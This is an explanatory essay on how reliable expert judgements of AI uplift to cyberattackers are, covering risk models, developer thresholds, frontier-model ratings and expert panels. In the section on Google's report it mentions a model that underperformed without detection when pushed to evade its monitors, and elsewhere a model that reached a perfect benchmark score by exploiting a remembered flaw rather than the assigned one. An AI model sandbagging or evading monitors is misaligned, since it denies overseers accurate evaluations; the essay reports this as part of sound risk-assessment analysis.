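# How much to trust expert estimates of AI uplift to cyberattackers

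## What an uplift estimate is

An uplift estimate is a judgement of how much an AI system helps someone attack computers. AI developers rely on these estimates to decide whether a model is safe to release, and governments rely on them to decide what to require of developers. Most estimates come from people who work in security, who test a model or study the results of other people's tests and judge how much more an attacker could do with it. Few experiments have measured uplift directly, so risk assessments often depend on these judgements.

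Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed, volume or damage that comes from access to AI, compared with the same attacker without it. The baseline is the attacker's success, or the expected harm, without the AI. If a criminal uses a chatbot and then breaks into a company's network, that isn't yet evidence of uplift, because the same criminal might have got in anyway. Uplift can also be zero or negative. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run experiments on how AI changes people's performance. The paper calls the usual label, "human uplift study", a misnomer because not all of these experiments find an improvement.

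"Without the AI" can mean several things. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group SaferAI, uses as its baseline a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to matter. One developer's safety framework instead sets its threshold at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, which now include other AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) pointed out that the framework gives no number for "material".

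Suppose a novice breaks into a certain kind of network 10% of the time with a search engine, 22% of the time with last year's free model and 25% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over the search engine and 3 points over the free model. The larger figure measures how much AI has changed the threat, and the smaller one measures what this release adds. Always using the smaller figure leads to what an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem, in which each model adds little to the one before it while the total keeps climbing.

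### Points and multiples

Uplift can be stated in percentage points or as a multiple. If AI raises an attacker's success rate from 25%, a baseline that one expert panel also used, to 35%, the rate rises by 10 percentage points, to 1.4 times the baseline. If AI raises the success rate of a harder attack from 2% to 4%, the rate rises by only 2 points but doubles. AI therefore seems to matter more for the first attack when uplift is given in points, and more for the second when it is given as a multiple.

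Uplift is defined as either a difference or a ratio. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines it as risk with the AI assistant minus risk without it. Murray and colleagues divide instead of subtracting, so an uplift of 1 means no change.

Percentage points are the better guide for counting victims. In 1,000 attempts, the first attacker gains 100 extra successes and the second gains 20. Those 20 may still be the bigger worry if the second attack shuts down a power station and the first steals a mailing list, but damage belongs in a separate number.

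The baseline limits how large a multiple can be, because success can't exceed 100%. An attacker who starts at 25% can improve at most fourfold, while one who starts at 2% can improve up to fiftyfold. Very large multiples can only come from attacks that nearly always fail today, and the baseline for those attacks is hard to estimate. Small errors in a low baseline also change the multiple a lot. If AI raises success to 4%, a baseline of 2% gives a multiple of 2 and a gain of 2 points, while a baseline of 1% gives a multiple of 4 and a gain of 3 points. At a baseline of zero, the multiple is undefined. Murray and colleagues give the case of amateur hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody does this now, there is no rate to multiply, and an expert has to propose an absolute number instead.

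### Success is only one of the things that can rise

A break-in that works more often is the most obvious form of uplift. But AI might also bring in people who would never have tried, let each of them try more often, or make each success more costly for the victim. Murray and colleagues build their risk model, a breakdown of a harm into factors that experts estimate one at a time, from these four quantities:

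expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They use "efficacy uplift" for the change in an attack's chance of success, and "volume uplift" for the change in total attempts (the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes). They also define "target uplift", the change in attackers' ability to go after larger and better-defended victims, but have no simple formula for it.

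In a made-up example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, a quarter of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The total is 500 successes and $50 million in harm. If AI only raises the success rate to 35%, the harm is $70 million. If it also draws in 20 more groups and lets every group make 30 attempts, the harm is $126 million, about two and a half times the baseline, though no single factor has grown by more than half. A specialist who is asked whether a model "helps attackers", and who thinks only about whether break-ins work, would estimate an uplift of 1.4 times, which is the increase in the success rate.

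Speed acts through the four factors rather than being one of them. A group that needs half the time for each break-in can attempt twice as many, or can finish before the defenders react. Experimenters often measure speed separately. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the research institute RAND with 157 people, half of whom had AI. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technically trained people were 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The trial measured two kinds of uplift on different scales, and a one-line summary could lead with either.

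The volume and speed of attacks may matter more than their success rate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and unlikely to change their basic goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

### Why nobody can read uplift off attack statistics

Comparing the number of attacks before and after attackers got AI can give a misleading estimate of uplift, because other things also affect the count. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked at phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed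 to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away free web domains. If that drop were treated as an effect of AI, ChatGPT would appear to have reduced phishing.

Data on past cyberattacks are also sparse. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers publish very little, and mostly about attacks that worked. Victims have reputations to protect and can report only what they notice. Most failed attempts go uncounted, so even the plain success rate of a given type of attack, which is half of any uplift figure, has to be estimated.

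Evidence that attackers use AI is now much stronger than it was in 2023. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had observed this rise since September, with more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. The agency said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. This is good evidence of adoption, but it doesn't give an uplift figure, because some of those attackers would have attacked anyway with older tools, and nobody knows how many. Timing is also a difficulty. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, while experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

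AI companies can see what attackers typed, which outsiders can't. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts that it had enough detail about, so they are not a random sample of attackers, or even of the accounts it banned. Nobody observed the same people working without Claude, so the company had to devise a scoring scheme to estimate how much Claude had helped them, and those scores are also judgements of uplift.

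Harm can also stay flat while attackers' ability grows. The Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* raises the possibility that some attackers hold back because they fear retaliation, not because they lack the means. A large gain in their ability might not show up in statistics on harm.

### From a test score to a judgement

Developers do have plenty of test results. One common test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of these tasks. According to figures that Murray and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the set in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025.

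That is a large gain in capability, meaning what the model can do under test, but capability is different from risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda split risk into three parts: a way to misuse the model, how often people will misuse it in that way, and how much damage follows. A test can identify the first but only partly helps estimate the second, because whether attackers adopt the tool also depends on factors such as what it saves them and how easy it is to use. A test score doesn't measure the damage.

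Lukošiūtė and Swanda's phishing case shows how much a model's skill at a task can differ from the help it gives criminals. Researchers had shown repeatedly that language models write fluent emails. But if phishing fell sharply when free web domains disappeared, writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals. Fluency may even have been the wrong skill to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, and better writing would be of little use to those scammers.

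Higher benchmark scores haven't closed the gap between test results and real-world capability. David Slater co-founded Armadin, which sells simulated attacks by AI agents. He said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that, with extra training and human expertise, his firm's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. In his view, those benchmarks covered only the "bare bones fundamentals" and were far from showing what a system could do in a real environment. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), from the same summer, similarly concludes that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's performance on offensive tasks or tracking it over time.

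The direct way to measure uplift is a controlled study, like RAND's, which compares people who have AI with similar people who don't on the same tasks. These studies are slow and expensive, and they only cover models that already exist. They also can't test the cases that worry governments most, because no one can recruit a hostile state's best hackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, no objectively verifiable data link a benchmark score to a change in any of their risk factors, so they ask experts.

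*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the kind of question experts are asked: if a certain coding task is the hardest that a model can solve, how likely is a crime group with full access to that model to succeed in developing a certain type of malware? To answer, the expert has to guess what else such a model could do, then imagine how the criminals would use it and what defences they would meet.

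### Practitioners, panels and calibration

A practitioner estimate is a judgement of uplift by one or a few working security specialists, usually made while they test a model or review its results. A panel estimate combines the judgements of several experts who answered the same questions under a set procedure. SaferAI's project used both. Nine experts gave estimates for one ransomware scenario, discussed them and then gave estimates again. In other parts of the project, a single specialist reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the specialist's proposed changes.

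A panel offers some protection against one member's blind spot, but much less against a mistake that all the members share. People who read the same threat reports and attend the same conferences may well share some mistakes.

To judge whether to believe either kind of estimate, we would want to know the experts' calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches what happens. Suppose a specialist gives each of ten separate events a 70% chance. She is well calibrated, at least at that level, if seven of them happen, and overconfident if only four do. The same test works for ranges. If someone gives twenty ranges and is 90% sure of each, about eighteen should contain the true value.

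Calibration has to be judged over many estimates, so one striking hit or miss is weak evidence of it. Experts who agree might also all be far from the true value, as Murray and colleagues note about their own panel. Knowing the subject isn't quite the same as being calibrated either. In a small check on one reviewer, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. He could therefore recognise a bad number, but the check didn't test whether the things he calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. That is very hard to find out for uplift, because the true answers rarely become known.

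### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Estimating how much a given model helps a cyberattacker requires knowledge of attackers and defences, while predicting when models will reach a given level of ability requires a view on the pace of AI research. An expert can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

SaferAI's wording, "if a model could solve this task", contains no date, so it separates estimates of uplift from predictions of timing. The project's top level was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in the chosen benchmarks. By the last quarter of 2025, as the project was publishing its estimates, Slater's company had concluded that public benchmarks were "totally saturated", according to Axios. An expert who expected such a model in 2028 would have been badly wrong about timing, but could still have judged correctly what it would do for a ransomware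 gang.

The answer to the first question also depends on how long people have used AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with a model today and how well they would do after a few years of practice with it. Another expected little uplift for a complete newcomer to AI and possibly a good deal more for the same person six months later.

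## How developers and governments use practitioners' judgement

A developer has to assess a new model before most attackers have used it, so it can't wait to see what people can do with the model after six months of practice. Instead, it runs tests, and security specialists interpret the results. Their conclusions help the company decide whether to release the model, who gets access, and how strong to make the safeguards (refusals, filters, account bans and other measures against misuse).

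### From a threat scenario to a release

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, companies begin with a threat scenario, a description of who attacks what, by which route and with how much damage. They draw ideas for scenarios from past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack, and from workshops and surveys of experts. They then divide the attack into stages and look for bottlenecks, the stages where most attackers fail today.

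Deciding which step of an attack is the bottleneck is already a judgement about uplift. A specialist who thinks the hard part is finding new software flaws will want tests of flaw-finding. If the hard part is actually staying hidden inside the network afterwards, the company will precisely measure the wrong skill, as researchers may have done with the fluency of phishing emails.

After the tests, experts interpret the results and the developer compares them with a threshold in its safety framework. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, and someone has to judge whether they are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

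OpenAI asked whether GPT-6 Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to cause three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions. This is a question about uplift, but the company's threshold is based on a different question.

### Words that only judgement can settle

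In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare the industry's thresholds. The table paraphrases three developers' thresholds and identifies the terms that no test can settle alone. A zero-day, which several thresholds mention, is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A hardened system is one with extra protection against attack.

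| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Terms left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by running whole operations against protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel" |
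| Anthropic, policy version 2.2 | Greatly improve or automate advanced attacks that destroy things | "significantly", "sophisticated", "complex", "hard-to-detect" |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help enough with major attacks to add expected harm on a very large scale | "sufficient", "high-impact", "severe" |

OpenAI's Critical level mentions no attacker or baseline, so a specialist applying it has to judge capability, meaning what the model can do alone. Google DeepMind's level is the only one of the four that refers to additional expected harm. Applying it literally would require estimating every factor in a risk model, both with and without the AI. A model that could break into any browser, but only at a million dollars in computing per break-in, might well meet OpenAI's Critical threshold and fall short of Google DeepMind's, even if specialists agreed on the facts.

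Microsoft's framework refers to "meaningful" uplift and Amazon's to "material" uplift. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what such words mean, and that this makes companies hard to compare. It also finds limited consensus on best practice in security, so "hardened" has no fixed meaning either. Most frameworks focus on help for low-skilled attackers and contain little about the best-resourced groups, though these could do the most damage. Companies also have not settled whether to count small gains spread over thousands of novices in the same way as one large gain for a single group.

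Jackson and colleagues are more critical. They argue that many thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, and are weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. They want numerical thresholds, even if the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. As of January 2026, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold for it, and xAI relied instead on what it called a "basic refusal policy".

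### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and "expert assessments". It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its tightened security rules. The experts' view had a practical effect almost at once, but OpenAI didn't publish who they were or how likely they thought Astra was to meet the Critical threshold.

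The system card of 3 September says much more about what the experts saw. OpenAI staff supervised long tests in which Astra tried to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer). They could step in for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

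The security company Irregular, a contractor, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Irregular's results don't necessarily contradict this, because a target that OpenAI's staff called hardened may not have been "fully hardened" by Irregular's standard. Outsiders can't check, since OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that might still be unpatched. The threshold also requires success against "many" systems. The staff's own tests covered one browser and one kernel, though Irregular's wider set of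 successes helps meet that requirement. The rating looks reasonable, but another competent team could have rated Astra only "High" on the same results.

The cybersecurity part of the card gives no probability for the rating and no cut-off score for any test. For biology, however, OpenAI set cut-offs for three new tests of Critical capability after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model had to predict how mutations change a protein's activity. The cut-off was 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI called the cut-offs preliminary and difficult to set, and a survey of 14 people could easily be wrong. Still, readers can see how far below the cut-off the model scored, and critics can argue for a different one.

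OpenAI launched Astra despite its Critical rating, less than four weeks after the August warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and would at first give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

By then the company had made a second judgement, that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. In tests with prompts written to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has filters and monitoring behind the refusals, so the true figure could be much lower. Someone has to estimate how much lower, and that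 estimate matters as much to the final risk as the capability rating does.

### An outside test of the rating

OpenAI gave its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the same Critical rating, according to a passage quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) says the cyber tests "inform" the assessment, which is consistent with the earlier practice of leaving the final step to judgement.

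Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which bears on the rating. Government researchers built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

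The institute's accompanying post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), adds that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI had rated Sol "High" and both Astra models "Critical", so the government test divided the models the same way the company's specialists had. The institute thought its results supported the Critical rating, though the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The match is some evidence that OpenAI's specialists judged well, but it is a single comparison, and it tests their judgement of capability rather than of uplift.

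### Anthropic's decisions without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's wording in the table comes from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. Jackson and colleagues found no risk level attached to that wording. Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

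In Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, the policy's formal evaluations cover chemical and biological weapons and AI autonomy. *Overview*, from the same outside summary, explains that Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its cyber abilities, not because the policy required it. In a test on the Firefox browser, the model succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it to vetted partners for defensive work and decided against general release. Judgement about cyber risk therefore had its largest effect where no written threshold applied.

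For later models, Anthropic has partly replaced estimating how dangerous a model is with judging which earlier model it most resembles. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as far less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, and the company therefore gave it safeguards similar to those on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Ranking two models is much easier than estimating harm, because developers can run the same tests on both. But a ranking carries forward any mistake in the safeguards chosen for the earlier model. If those on Opus 4.8 were too weak for a model of its ability, a ranking wouldn't reveal it.

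The tests behind these comparisons come from inside and outside the company. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five of its own cyber evaluations alongside AISI's tests on simulated networks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Deciding who should get which version required judging the applicants as well as the model. The outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the system card still covers cyber in its own section, separate from the formal policy evaluations.

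Anthropic often states its confidence in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" for its claims about misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend). In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain. These terms don't show whether the estimate rose by half or by a factor of ten.

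Google follows a similar sequence. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), moves from threat modelling to an assessment against capability levels, then to outside testing. Cybersecurity has its own section, and Google runs a trusted-access programme. The report also considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed without being detected. Deliberate underperformance hardly threatens a Critical rating, since a model can't fake a working exploit, but it weakens any expert judgement, based on test results, that a model is below a threshold.

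### What governments ask for

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. Cyber offence is one of the risks they must always consider. They can choose the form of the estimate, which can be a probability distribution, a range of damage in euros or a single word such as "moderate". They can therefore meet this duty without giving a number that someone could later compare with events.

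The US National Academies also found no accepted framework for measuring risk and capability, though they gave the subject a chapter in their 2026 consultation. Two specialists can therefore read the same results differently without either breaking a professional standard. The document is itself a "rapid expert consultation", so governments that consult it are relying on expert judgement about how to proceed with little besides expert judgement.

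Governments also make such judgements themselves. AISI had to decide what a realistic, well-defended company network looks like before it could build one. Constantin reported that after the GPT-6.2 Astra result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. This process gave companies practical advice, but no estimate of how much more often attackers would succeed against them.

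Jackson and colleagues consider government thresholds vague too, and propose Bayesian networks as a remedy for both industry and government. A Bayesian network is a set of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. In a made-up example, experts give a 60% chance that a model can write phishing emails good enough to fool trained staff. They think a campaign against a given company has a 30% chance of success if the model has this skill and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10%, or 22%. If a test later proves that the model has the skill, the figure rises to 30%.

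Much of this still comes from judgement. Test results can inform the 60%, but the SaferAI team found little data behind numbers like the 30% and the 10%. Unlike a "Critical" rating, though, the calculation shows each guess separately, so a critic who accepts the first number but rejects the second can change it and recalculate.

### Why companies use informal judgement anyway

Speed is one good reason to ask a few specialists instead of a panel. OpenAI paused some of its work within days of getting new test results, and no company could recruit and question a panel overnight. For a decision about whether to tighten security now, a quick answer from three good specialists may be more useful than a careful one next month.

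Specialists also notice problems that a score doesn't show. An automatic check would have counted Astra's first browser break-in as a success, but browser experts saw that some protections were missing. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can exploit known flaws. OpenAI found that in one task Astra had failed to exploit the flaw it was given and had used a different published flaw from memory. Someone who reads the record of that run will trust the perfect score less.

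Staff and contractors also have better access than an outside panel, which would often have to judge from a summary. They can work with a model before release, sometimes without its safeguards, and can examine unpatched flaws that would be dangerous to publish. But they may also have a stake in the answer, because the developer employs or pays them.

The main problem is that nobody can check these judgements for calibration. Suppose a company says that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability in each of ten models, and six turn out to have it. Its experts were well calibrated if they meant about 60% each time, but they badly underestimated the danger if they meant 10%. The phrase fits both cases, so the company can't tell from the outcome how well calibrated its experts were. A single company-wide conclusion also hides disagreement, so readers can't tell whether every specialist agreed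 that Astra was Critical or only a narrow majority did.

Safeguards make these judgements even harder to check later. If a company rates a model as dangerous and restricts it, and no major attack follows, harm statistics can't show whether the restrictions worked or the rating was too high.

Developers could partly fix this by recording specialists' forecasts before each test. Before AISI ran its test, for example, each OpenAI specialist could have written down a probability that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into Zero Energy. That takes a few minutes, reveals no secret exploit and doesn't delay a decision. After a few dozen such tests, the company would know whose forecasts of what models can do to trust. It would still not know who is good at judging how much more harm attackers cause with a model, given what it can do.

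## How expert panels are questioned, and what they answered

An expert panel leaves a written record of each member's numerical estimates and reasons, which a company's "cannot rule out" statement does not provide. Organisers usually follow some version of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts then answer again. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. They also cite a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

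Both of SaferAI's panels on cyberattacks used a lighter form of Delphi, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that it grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgements about biosecurity. Its designers later tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011.

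### Four steps and a four-part question

In the Investigate step, each expert studies the question alone and writes down a private estimate, with reasons. The organisers then show everyone all the answers, and in the Discuss step a facilitator takes the group through the points on which they differ most. The experts don't have to reach agreement. Hemming and colleagues want them to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and question one another's reasoning. Two people who give 20% and 60% for "a successful ransomware attack" may disagree only about whether success means locking the victim's files or getting paid.

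In the Estimate step, each expert gives a second private answer, which can match the first. Finally, the organisers aggregate the second answers arithmetically, for instance by averaging them. If the discussion didn't persuade an expert, her answer still counts, whereas a group that had to agree on one number might outvote her.

For each quantity, SaferAI asks an expert for four things in this order:

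1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

If an expert answers 20%, 60%, 35% and 80% to a question about an attack's chance of success, her best guess is 35% and she is 80% sure that the true chance is between 20% and 60%.

Hemming and colleagues ask for the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. To name a lowest and a highest value, an expert has to think of reasons why AI might hardly help and why it might help a great deal. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as 0% to 100%. The lowest confidence an expert can give is 50%, because someone who is only 40% sure of her range believes the truth is more likely to lie outside it, which is rarely what she means.

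The fourth part exists because experts' ranges are often too narrow for the confidence they claim. Many surveys ask every expert for a range they are 90% sure of. The IDEA form lets each expert choose her own range, then asks how confident she is in it. An expert who would have given 30% to 45% as her "90%" range may admit, when asked separately about her confidence, that she is only 60% sure. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues in which this format reduced overconfidence.

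Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part for a single event, such as whether a particular company gets hacked next year, because people struggle to say how sure they are of their own probability. SaferAI keeps it for the steps of an attack. That seems reasonable, since SaferAI wants the average success rate over many attempts, and an expert can sensibly be 80% sure that such a rate lies between 20% and 60%.

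The protocol doesn't specify whether an expert's "best guess" means the most likely value, the median or the average. These can differ widely for a quantity like the cost of an attack, because a few very expensive attacks raise the average. SaferAI treats the best guess as the most likely value when it fits a distribution to each expert's answers.

### The pilot of March 2025

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's first trial of the protocol, which covered one step of one attack. In the scenario, a crime group sends carefully targeted phishing emails to one of America's largest listed companies, gets in, installs malware and then steals data or money, or demands a ransom. The panel estimated only how likely the group was to succeed in developing and deploying the malware, assuming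 that the phishing had worked. The experts also had to assume that no safeguards limited the criminals' use of the AI model's capabilities.

The organisers asked the experts how likely the group was to succeed if a certain task from Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, was the hardest its AI model could solve. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The panel then went through five tasks in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had needed. The last two columns of the table average the second-round answers that Murray and colleagues published for each of the two discussion groups.

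| Hardest task the model can solve | What the solver has to do | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | Find hidden text in a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | Exploit a memory flaw in a small program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | Get past a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | Escape from a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
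| Frog WAF | Get past a web firewall and run commands | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Each task took 15 minutes. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and give a first estimate, five to read and discuss each other's answers, and two and a half to revise their estimates. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had helped write the descriptions, and one of Cybench's creators had checked them. The published answers are single percentages rather than ranges, so the pilot tested the protocol's rounds but apparently not its four-part question.

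SaferAI invited 20 experts and 11 accepted, but two of those couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. The team excluded two of the seven who answered everything because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. The published answers for the three hardest tasks therefore come from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. The paper's list of participants includes one of its own authors.

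Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. With a model that could solve all of Cybench, they put it at 40% to 65%. (Four Cybench tasks had taken human teams longer than Frog WAF, one of them 24 hours, so the panel never considered a model that could solve quite everything.)

The experts split into two groups on the hardest task. Their five final answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, and the average, 58%, falls between the two groups. The estimate for this task matters most today, now that David Slater's company has agents that pass every public cyber benchmark.

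The two groups disagreed about how much a model that can solve a capture-the-flag task would help criminals. Group A reasoned that it would help a lot, because the tasks are hard and many criminals have limited technical skills. Group B argued that the tasks are too self-contained, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Further Cybench results couldn't settle this argument, because both groups had already assumed that the model solved the task. Watching criminals of ordinary skill, or people like them, try to build malware with such a model might settle it.

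The discussions may have caused part of the split between the groups. Before discussing the first task, Group A's members gave answers from 27% to 35%, while two members of Group B answered about 25% and the third answered 75%. After the discussion, the third member came down to 30%. On the next task, Group A's first answers were between 35% and 55%, and Group B's were between 25% and 30%. By the last task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. Because the members of each group influenced one another, the five people's opinions aren't independent. The groups were too small to show whether the discussion or the choice of members mattered more, but reshuffling the groups after each task would have helped to separate the two effects.

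The experts also kept asking how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the task every time or just once. The pilot's wording left these points open, and the team noticed that the experts were making slightly different assumptions when they answered.

### The study of December 2025

In SaferAI's second study, the experts had much more time and a clearer question. A model now counted as able to solve a task if it succeeded more than nine times out of ten. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached agreed to take part, and the team asked those nine about ransomware attacks on small companies by an organised crime group.

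The experts estimated ten factors in this scenario, including the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the size of the ransom and the chance of success at various steps. They estimated each factor for five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates, each with the four numbers and a written reason. Over two rounds, each person gave 400 numbers. The experts worked at their own pace over several weeks, and superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

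The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their answers on quantities also moved further apart as the imagined AI became more capable. Lorenz and Fritz, who analysed the individual answers, report that the average first-round answer was 22 groups for the weakest AI and 52 for the strongest, compared with a baseline of 10. After the discussion, the median (the middle of the nine answers) for the strongest AI was 30. This may be lower than the first-round average because some experts changed their minds, because a few very high answers had pulled that average up, or both.

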